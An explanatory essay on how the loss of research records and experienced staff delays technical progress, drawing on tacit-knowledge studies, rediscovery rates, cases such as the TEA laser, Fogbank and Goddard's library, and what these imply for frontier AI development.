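# How Far the Loss of Research Records and Key People Delays Technical Progress, and What That Means for AI

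## Where technical knowledge is kept and what counts as a delay

Technical knowledge is whatever an organisation has to know to make something work, such as a telescope, a vaccine or a large AI model. Organisations can lose it when archives burn, servers fail, managers lay off experienced people, or an enemy deliberately destroys the work. Most questions about such losses are about time, such as how many months losing its archive or a third of its experienced staff would delay a laboratory. The question now arises for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date), because forecasts, security plans and proposed treaties all depend on how fast a developer, or the world, could recover what it lost.

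NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, known for its work on the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, recently lost many of its staff and its library. By some estimates it lost about a third of its staff, which left about 6,600 people, Riddle (2026) reported for NPR. The library closed at the start of January 2026. It held tens of thousands of books, documents and journals, many of them not digitised or available anywhere else, according to a New York Times article that Price (2025) relayed. NASA planned to review the holdings over 60 days, store some in a warehouse and throw the rest away. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, answered that Goddard's staff would still get books through interlibrary loan (Riddle, 2026). Both statements may be true, but of different items. Staff would wait a few days for a textbook that another library owns, but losing a test report that existed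 only at Goddard could mean running the test again. So no one can estimate how many months the closure will delay work without knowing which of the library's holdings survive, and where.

### The places where knowledge sits

Knowledge of how to build something usually sits in several places at once:

- Documents and code, including drawings, notebooks and data. These are cheap to copy, but people often don't. A fire in South Korea in 2025 destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' work files on a government cloud drive that had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.
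- People, who carry skill, judgement and the memory of what failed.
- Working teams. Argote and Fahrenkopf (2016), in *Knowledge transfer in organizations*, look for an organisation's knowledge in its members, tasks and tools and in the networks that connect them. Argote's earlier article with Ingram, *Knowledge transfer* (2000), argued that the interactions among people, tasks and tools are the hardest part to move, because they are the least likely to fit a new setting. Hiring the same number of equally good people therefore does not restore a team.
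- Equipment and materials. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once depended in each laboratory on a single technician with "golden hands", writes Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Laboratories now buy a machine, and anyone who has trained on it can do the job.
- Finished products, which a successor or a rival can study. A trained AI model is an odd case. Whoever has its weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it with none of its makers present, but the weights come with no instructions for training the next model.
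- The public literature.
- Copies in the hands of rivals or spies. Soviet spies stole American blueprints for the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts. A fire in the American archive would not have touched those.

A bakery shows how knowledge kept in one place can make up for a loss in another. If the recipe book burns, the head baker can rewrite it over a weekend. If the head baker leaves, the book still lists the quantities and oven times, and an assistant who worked at the same bench knows roughly how the dough should feel, so the bread may be poor for a few weeks. If the book, the baker and the assistant are all gone, the owner has only published cookbooks, a loaf in the freezer and a former employee who sells something very similar across town. Recovery might then take months, though much less time than it took to invent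 bread.

Real accidents follow the same pattern. In December 2021, an error during a backup at Kyoto University deleted about 34 million files (about 77 terabytes) belonging to 14 research groups. Four of the groups could not restore their files from backup, according to the university's notice in StorageNewsletter's *Kyoto University Lost 77TB of Research Data Due to “Accident” During Backup* (2022), while the other ten presumably suffered something closer to a nuisance.

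The Iranian missile strike on Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science in June 2025 shows more clearly than most disasters how losses depend on where knowledge is kept, because it hit laboratories but hurt nobody. Leeat Yankielowicz-Keren, who runs a tumour immunology laboratory there, told The Jerusalem Post (2025) that her team's written data were safe and that money could replace the instruments. The tumour samples, which had taken five years to collect from patients in several countries, were one of a kind. Jacob Hanna's students saved hundreds of their group's frozen cell lines by moving them into spare tanks that Hanna had put in the basement in case of war, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Israeli scientists scramble to save work after Iranian missile hits labs* (2025).

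### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is written down in words, numbers, drawings or code, and others can copy it without the author's help. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definitions Carrigan quotes, stress that it can be passed on "by impersonal means", such as a computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not written down, and sometimes cannot.

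The second idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy and wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentioned that witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 facial features, but that the result served as only one clue among several. He conceded that careful study can identify some of the movements in a skill. But a learner who has practised each movement separately still has to find the knack of combining them.

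Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades watching physicists at work, applied the idea of tacit knowledge to laboratory science. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as things scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters a great deal when estimating a delay, because a few good interviews before the experts left would have saved what they had never written down, while only a successor who had worked beside them could have preserved what nobody can write down.

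In a later piece, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge more finely, into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because people are keeping a secret or because an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins thinks that much of what the builders of an early type of laser had to learn in person was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, and science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group, and nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

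Collins adds that all three usually occur together and feel the same to the person trying to learn. A team that has lost its experts therefore can't easily tell whether it is missing a page of notes or ten years of practice. Even a missing page can cause delay. Iran's centrifuge engineers had plenty of documents but did not know of one simple precaution during assembly. Carrigan's estimate for finding it by trial and error is probably weeks of delay and a number of wrecked machines. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if enough tacit knowledge disappeared, the world could in effect uninvent nuclear weapons. Dennis claims more modestly that a programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but probably does not stop.

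### What counts as a delay

A delay is the date someone reaches a capability after a loss minus the date they would have reached it without the loss. The second date is hypothetical, so it has to be estimated.

In a 1964 book, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how far the United States would have fallen behind if nobody had invented railroads. He worked out how farm goods would have moved by water and wagon and compared the cost with that of the real network. He concluded that Americans would have reached their income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890, a delay of three months for a technology that most historians had considered indispensable. The review by the economist Lance Davis shows how much the answer depends on substitutes. For transport within regions, Fogel first put the loss at 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of national output, but it fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 per cent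 once he allowed for the extra canals and better roads that people would have built. Economists have since produced much larger estimates of what the railroads were worth, so the three-month figure should not carry much weight. Fogel's method is still useful, because an estimate that assumes people would not adapt to a loss will come out too high.

The time the original work took is also a poor guide to the length of the delay. Losing tumour samples that took five years to collect does not imply a five-year delay, since the laboratory kept its data and now knows which samples were worth having. Even a group that has lost everything else usually still knows that the work can be done. A physicist told Collins that nobody who tried to build a helium–neon laser would believe it could work unless they already knew it did, because getting one started takes so much patience.

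Local delay falls on the organisation that suffered the loss, while world delay holds back the most advanced work anywhere. The two can differ greatly. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, with a quality factor (the standard measure of this) of up to 400 million. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, when Glasgow succeeded. By then its physicists had visited Moscow, and a Moscow physicist had twice come to work in their laboratory. Collins attributes at least some of the gap to missing tacit knowledge. No one had lost anything in this case, but the same distinction applies. The Western laboratories were two decades behind, yet there was no world delay because Moscow already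 had the result.

If the leader suffers the loss, the world has to wait for the next group to catch up. The follower lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching the same level. If the nearest rival is four months behind and keeps up its pace, the world delay cannot exceed four months, even if the leader needs years to recover. The delay can be longer if the rival had been learning from the leader, because the rival then slows down too. With no rival, the world has to wait until the leader rebuilds or someone else finds the result again. How long rediscovery takes depends on the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per year that someone finds a missing result, given that nobody has found it yet.

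Losses also differ in whether the delay they cause stays fixed or grows. If an organisation loses half a year of finished work and then carries on at its old speed, every later milestone arrives half a year late, whether it was due next year or in ten years. If it keeps all its finished work but from then on moves at 80 per cent of its old speed, a milestone that was one year off comes three months late, and one that was eight years off comes two years late. An archive fire tends to cause a fixed delay, while the departure of a third of the staff tends to cause a growing one, at least until their replacements have learned the work.

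An organisation can suffer both at once. If it loses L years of finished work and its speed drops to a fraction s of what it was, a milestone that was T years away arrives late by

(T + L)/s − T

years. With the numbers above and a milestone two years off, that comes to about thirteen and a half months. The two losses taken separately would add up to twelve. The extra six weeks arise because the slower organisation also has to redo the lost work at its slower speed.

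### Why delays are hard to measure

Organisations rarely lose knowledge without losing other things at the same time. Physics World's *NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center hit by significant downsizing* reports that Goddard's staff left while the centre was closing a third of its buildings and facing a large budget cut, and that some of this happened during a 43-day government shutdown. According to Eisner (2026), in *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*, employees say abrupt relocations have since deprived them of equipment and colleagues they need to build spacecraft. If a Goddard mission flies two years late, nobody will be able to say how much of the delay was caused by the loss of engineers and how much by the loss of equipment, the library or money.

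Estimates from the people involved are a limited guide to the length of a delay. Days after the Weizmann strike, the computer scientist David Harel hoped to be back in his laboratory within two weeks. Eldad Tzahor, a heart researcher who had lost everything, guessed about a year. The institute's president, Alon Chen, said that the missiles had erased decades of research and that the institute would have to start from scratch. These estimates are largely compatible, since Harel was talking about a room with broken windows and Chen about accumulated work. Calcalist's *Weizmann Institute rebuilds after Iranian missile strike* (2026) reported that nine months later workers had restored 72 of the 77 damaged buildings, but the destroyed research remained lost. The number of restored buildings therefore gives little indication of when Tzahor's experiments caught up. People's interests also bias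 their estimates, because a scientist appealing for funds has reason to give a high figure and an official defending a closure has reason to give a low one.

Estimates of delay are also biased by which cases get recorded. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that the organisations one can observe at any moment are the survivors of a process that has eliminated many others, and that books and the business press favour the successful ones. Programmes that lost their people and never recovered mostly lack the veterans, archives and official histories that recovered programmes have, so average recovery times come out too short. Hardly anyone writes up a loss that was quickly repaired from a backup, which biases the average the other way. For long delays, the missing failures are probably the bigger problem. A programme that never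 recovers has no recovery time to include in an average, and it may have ended for a reason unrelated to how hard the work would have been to resume, such as its sponsor losing interest. The most useful evidence comes from events that remove one thing and leave most of the rest, such as the sudden death of a scientist whose papers and colleagues remain.

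## How often lost ideas are found again independently

Researchers can't easily observe how long it takes to rediscover a lost result, because the people best able to rediscover a result have usually heard of it already and moved on. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases where two people made the same discovery at nearly the same time, before either knew of the other's work.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and sunspots, which four observers discovered in 1611. In a few entries, the discoveries are far apart in time. Gregor Mendel worked out basic laws of heredity in 1865, but hardly anyone noticed, and three botanists found them again in 1900. By 1961 another sociologist,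 Robert Merton, had collected 261 cases, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Merton remarked in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that people had been noticing the pattern for centuries, and that the idea of multiple discovery had therefore itself been discovered more than once.

Merton argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of Merton's examples, which resembles the loss of an archive. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them without his help. But historians can count these as rediscoveries only because Cavendish's papers survived, and they can't count results that were lost with their notes and haven't been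 found since.

Lists also don't give the total number of discoveries they were drawn from. Merton's 261 cases would be a large share of a thousand discoveries but a negligible share of ten million. It is also often unclear what counts as the same discovery. Michaël Bikard recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics fiercely attacked the 1922 list for this weakness. The list credits the flying machine to both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley, whose full-sized aircraft crashed on both its launches in 1903.

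### Attempts at a frequency

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts at a better estimate. The oldest is a survey of 1,947 American academics in the spring of 1966, reported in Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60 per cent had been beaten to publishing a discovery at least once, and about a third worried that it would happen to their current work. Only 1.2 per cent said that it already had. Clancy reasons that if the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten to publication over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

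Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used database records rather than scientists' memories to identify teams working on the same protein structure. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, must deposit each finished structure in a shared database before a journal will publish it. The deposit usually stays secret for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure is public, neither can have copied the other's finished work. In 2013, for instance, a team in Leiden deposited its structure of an enzyme complex one week after a team in California deposited a nearly identical one. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. A finished project had a 2.9 per cent chance of losing to a rival before its own release. The biologists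 they surveyed guessed 27 per cent, so people inside a field can badly overestimate how close their rivals are.

Painter and colleagues, whose work Clancy describes, looked at technical terms instead. In articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011, they counted 3,488 terms that were new to the field and that later authors adopted. For 197 of these, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Some of those papers may have had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible.

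Other methods give far lower numbers. Bikard searched for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors regularly cite side by side in the same brackets, and found 10,927 pairs. The database held 29.3 million papers, so fewer than one in a thousand would have a twin. But the method can detect only papers with at least five citations, and it needs the full text of several papers that cite both, so it must miss many.

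Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 an American patent went to the first person to invent something, not the first to file, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compared them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years and found that the decisions equalled 0.02 per cent of the applications. This probably undercounts independent invention, since an inventor who learns that someone else was first has little reason to pay lawyers for a proceeding. Clancy also counted later applications that failed because an existing patent already covered them. By this measure, at most about 8 per cent of patents were reinvented within a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year, though he hesitates to put much weight on the number.

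These estimates differ more than a hundredfold, and much of the difference comes from how broadly each method counts independent discoveries. They all cover ordinary papers and patents, most of which hardly anyone would miss.

Potter looked only at famous inventions. He took about 190 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, dating from 1800 to 1970, and searched the history of each for other inventors. In 105 cases (55 per cent), someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72 cases (38 per cent), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but admits he will have made some mistakes.

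Lemley makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, citing surveys in which two or more independent teams produced almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count does not support "almost all", since he found no second effort of any kind for 85 of the inventions he studied. But obscure failures leave few records, and many would-be inventors stop when they hear that someone has succeeded, so Potter's percentages probably understate how often someone else would have produced the invention if the famous inventor had not. They also have no time limit, so nobody can convert them directly into a rate.

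### From a frequency to a waiting time

Clancy did convert the figures for scientific papers into a wait. If the rediscovery rate is p in every year, the chance that an idea is still unfound after t years is

(1 − p)^t.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Years until the chance of a find reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 34 |
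| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 |
| 30% | 17% | under 0.1% | 2 |

If an idea that its discoverer drops has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being found again each year, it is more likely than not to stay unfound for 20 years. Clancy presents this as a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on his assumption that a project takes one year. If a project takes two years, the chance of the idea staying unfound for 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

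Hill and Stein's data, by contrast, suggest a much higher rate of rediscovery. Their 2.9 per cent covers only the months between deposit and release, which corresponds to 6 to 16 per cent a year. At that rate, only 3 to 31 per cent of structures would remain unfound after 20 years. This is probably too optimistic for an idea picked at random, because every protein in the count was one that some team had thought worth months of work and had just solved. But for problems that people are actively working on, the best data in the field do not support a rate as low as 2 to 3 per cent.

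The same data come close to measuring a delay directly. Teams that had already deposited their structure when a rival beat them released it an average of 0.36 years after the rival. Without the winner, then, the structure would have been released a little over four months later. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure took 2.13 years. Many of them widened their projects after losing, which lengthened the wait, while some saved time by using the winner's structure as a template. The data don't measure the delay for proteins that only one team was working on.

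The formula also assumes a constant rate, but the rate can rise as tools improve. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but Potter thinks it was almost certainly impossible to build a working one with the materials of the time. If his patent had been destroyed in 1927, the chance of anyone making a working transistor would still have stayed near zero for years and then risen steeply. Bell Labs learned of his patent only when it filed its own in 1948. Merton argued more generally that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention.

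Differences between ideas have the opposite effect. Suppose one idea in ten has a 20 per cent chance of rediscovery each year and the other nine have a 0.5 per cent chance. The average is about 2.5 per cent, and the formula with that average leaves 61 per cent of the ideas unfound after 20 years. The true figure would be 82 per cent, because other people find nearly all the popular ideas early and almost nobody is looking for the rest. Using an average rate therefore greatly overstates how long a popular idea is likely to stay lost, and understates it for an obscure one.

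Even a correct rediscovery rate only tells us how long it takes to find a particular idea again. The delay in achieving what the idea was for can be much shorter, because people can use substitutes, as in Fogel's railroad estimate.

### Ideas that look important and ideas that turn out to be

Researchers crowd towards problems that look important, so if one team fails, another is often working on the same problem. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations a protein structure would earn, using only what scientists could have known before they started work, so that any attention a race brought to a paper would not affect the prediction. Clancy reports that proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and that the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures that came out of races earned 26 citations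 in five years, against 17 for the rest. Among projects in contention for the most prestigious journals, the chance of losing to a rival before release was about 8 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent overall.

Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are robust, but that the details could easily have gone differently. He chose his figure of 10 per cent a year for an important idea as an illustration rather than measuring it, but the direction is well supported.

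Clancy thinks independent rediscovery is less reliable for ideas that look minor beforehand but turn out to matter. Few people work on them, and if one person gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries. This fits Lemley's observation that true one-offs often came from an accident or an error in an experiment, since nobody else was working toward the same result.

Potter is less worried. His list includes inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, yet multiples are common in it. He calls this weak evidence because he did not sort the inventions by how promising they had looked at the time. A bigger problem is that a list of historic inventions can include only things that somebody invented. It leaves out ideas that one person nearly had in 1850 and nobody has had since, which are the ones Clancy has in mind.

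This means that when an organisation loses its records, the results it was proudest of are often the easiest for others to replace, because other teams were probably working on the same famous problems. No other team is looking for an odd reading that a technician wrote in the margin of a notebook and that would have made sense five years later. Nobody reports that kind of loss either, because nobody knows what the note would have led to.

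### When science split in two

Wars have occasionally separated scientists for long enough to show what each side finds without the other. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The economists also compared the titles of papers. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to their closest counterparts from Germany and its allies as to their closest American ones. During the war, their similarity to the enemy's papers fell each year. The decline stopped once journals were circulating again, but the two sides did not fully converge.

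If discoveries arrived on a fixed timetable, the two camps should have kept producing similar papers. But titles show only what people worked on, not whether they missed anything important. The war was also too short to test the rate of rediscovery, because at 2 to 3 per cent a year, each side would have rediscovered only 8 to 11 per cent of the other's results in four years.

Suppose that Soviet mathematicians had produced results steadily through 40 years of complete isolation during the Cold War. If Americans had independently found 2 to 3 per cent of the still-unknown results each year, between 58 and 69 per cent of all the results would still have been unknown to them at the end. Borjas and Doran, whose study Clancy draws on, found plenty of Soviet work that was unknown to Americans. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold had built up whole fields in Moscow on which Americans did much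 less work than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then turned to a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. As with the Moscow sapphires, there was a local delay of two decades but no delay for the world as a whole.

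Yet Clancy reports that when the barrier fell, neither the number of papers in American mathematics as a whole nor the citations to them changed much. Either the most important Soviet ideas had already crossed the border, or Americans had found them independently. To help separate these explanations, he suggests counting how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country had a Western equivalent. The Soviet case is consistent with a low rate of independent rediscovery for most results and a higher rate for the best, but neither rate can be estimated from it without such a count.

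### Two AI companies with the same result

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The hypothesis, which had stood for 27 years, concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of values. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), in the Russian science magazine N + 1, reports that the companies reached the result independently. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October.

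A constant rate can't explain this. If each company had had a 10 per cent chance every year, the chance of the second having a refutation within a month of the first would have been under 1 per cent. Companies can time their announcements, so the finds may have been further apart than the press releases. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the rate jumped for both companies at about the same time, when their models became good enough. Everyone could also see that the problem was important. The attraction was certainly not practical use, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. If either company had lost its proof in mid-October, the world would probably have waited days or weeks for the other's. But this kind of backup depends on the two companies being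 about equally advanced, and it doesn't help against a loss that affects both.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) appears to describe a second case. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, losing one company's work would have delayed the discovery of the weaknesses it found, and the case is better evidence of how many weaknesses exist than of how quickly a given one would be found again.

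Independence is also a matter of degree. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) studied engineers from rival firms who met every couple of months to write mobile phone standards. Inventors who had attended the same meeting in person were up to about five times as likely to produce similar inventions, with the likelihood rising to as much as 2.3 per cent. People who attend the same meetings may already have had more in common. But the result suggests that some apparently independent discoveries come from hints picked up in conversation, and that a rate measured among people who talk to each other overstates how often people who don't would find the same ideas.

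A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how much a hint can matter. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and his collaborator released a proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). They clearly had serious work of their own,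 but that does not settle what OpenAI knew.

Hearing about Buckmaster's work could have helped OpenAI even if it copied nothing, because knowing that a good mathematician thinks a certain method will work can save a rival months of trying others. If Buckmaster's account is right, OpenAI's proof would have come later had nobody there heard of his work, so the two efforts gave less protection against a loss than two independent ones would have. OpenAI's proof would have appeared on the same day anyway if its own account is right.

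## What written records can and cannot carry

People who inherit an organisation's documents after a loss often can't get the technology described in them to work, sometimes even when the people who wrote them are alive and willing to talk. The documents should still save them from having to rediscover what was written down.

### The laser nobody built from the papers alone

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run a gas laser at much more than half that pressure. The laboratory had been running one since 1968 but had kept it secret. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

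In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins visited the seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning someone who had a working laser, or by exchanging staff. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he traced involved a person moving for a long period. Twice, scientists told him they had tried and failed to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser.

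Some of this was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something and never enough to let anyone else do it. But the laboratories with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the machining impossibly difficult. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the two British groups would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

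Collins did not claim that building the laser from written sources alone was impossible. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. He also thought the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that nobody had learned its techniques as a student. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

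So the gaps in the papers delayed these laboratories by months rather than decades, as long as somebody who had built a laser would take their calls. Sharing this knowledge could also delay the people who had it. One of the inventors told Collins that talks and conferences had stopped his development work for a full year, in which he travelled 86,000 miles.

### What Glasgow learned from Moscow

Western laboratories took about 20 years to match the Moscow sapphire measurements, although most of the information they lacked would have fitted on a page. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group hung it in twenty different ways without getting a reading much above 20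 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. He returned with another in June 1999, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, the group measured more than 100 million. One of them soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists learned that Chekhov hung his crystals on much shorter threads than they did. One of the Moscow group's publications included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. Chekhov also pumped the air out for about half as long before each run and saved the best vacuum for the final ones, so he got through far more attempts. Above all, he persisted, making tiny changes for days before he believed a figure, whereas the Glasgow physicists used to accept one after a morning of similar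 readings.

The papers also couldn't give Western physicists enough reason to persist. Mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the reading too low, so a low reading could mean clumsy technique, an inferior crystal or a false claim from Moscow. Some Western scientists suspected the claim was false. The Glasgow group came to believe it after watching the Russians work for a few days, and they stayed confident through months of further failure.

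Glasgow first succeeded about a year after the first visit, with roughly three weeks of work side by side. The 20 years therefore mostly reflect how long the two sides went without that kind of contact, and are a poor guide to how hard the skill was to learn. An organisation that has lost its experts but can still reach someone who does the same work elsewhere should expect a delay closer to Glasgow's one year.

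### Fogbank

In the early 1990s the American government decided to stop making Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads, and to dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish an old type that contained Fogbank, so it needed the material again. Congress's auditor, GAO, reported in March 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

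NNSA had foreseen the danger, so it allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, planned to practise in a small pilot plant during construction, and considered developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of one of its earlier warhead programmes had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

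In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent only $22 million of that on solving the production problems. It spent another $23 million on the substitute, which it had taken up again, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready with no warheads to assemble.

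The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, published in its own journal in 2009. Most of the original workers were unavailable, so staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. The new plant's material was purer than the original, but the warhead needed the impurity. The original makers had relied on it without knowing that it mattered. No archive could have contained this fact, and interviews with the retiring staff would not have revealed it, though at best a veteran might have noticed that the new batches looked unfamiliar.

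NNSA disputes the usual account, denying that it lost the recipe for Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency conceded that retirements had complicated the job, but described the trouble as normal for any new plant making a complex material. It also called the new Fogbank at least as good as the old. NNSA had an interest in playing the matter down. Advocates of designing new warheads had an interest in playing it up, since they had used Fogbank to argue that refurbishing the old ones would not work in the long run, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. The group itself thinks production only needed some emphasis.

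The new plant started around the spring of 2006, and NNSA was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as the agency had originally estimated. GAO noted that the plant's opening and the warhead were late by almost exactly the same amount. If the builders had finished the plant on time, the loss of records and staff might not have delayed the warhead, though relearning the process would still have taken two years of work. Even a late plant might not have mattered much if the staff had stayed. NNSA planned to make up the lost year by building warheads faster and finish the programme on the original date, but its production officials doubted that they could do this without extra resources.

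Others have argued that weapons staff should pass on what they know before they leave. Buffett (2013) judged in an Air War College paper, *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, that neither the working environment nor the data system at the Livermore laboratory encouraged this. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has since devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving and sharing weapons knowledge, including new ways of teaching it. Such efforts can save only what current staff have noticed about their work.

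### South Africa's destroyed documents

South Africa stopped its nuclear weapons programme in November 1989 and then dismantled six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh. On 17 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, the day before he revealed to parliament that the weapons had existed. South African History Online reports that they destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, and that people later said the motive was to stop a future government from rebuilding the bombs.

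The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, already had people in the country. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) lists what they had to work with:

- Log books recording how workers had built each completed weapon, and brief handwritten lists of the parts they later took out.
- Accounts of the highly enriched uranium that had passed between the organisation that made it and the one that built the bombs.
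- Many thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant.
- Some damaged components, whose identification numbers the inspectors could compare with the log books.
- The staff, who answered questions.

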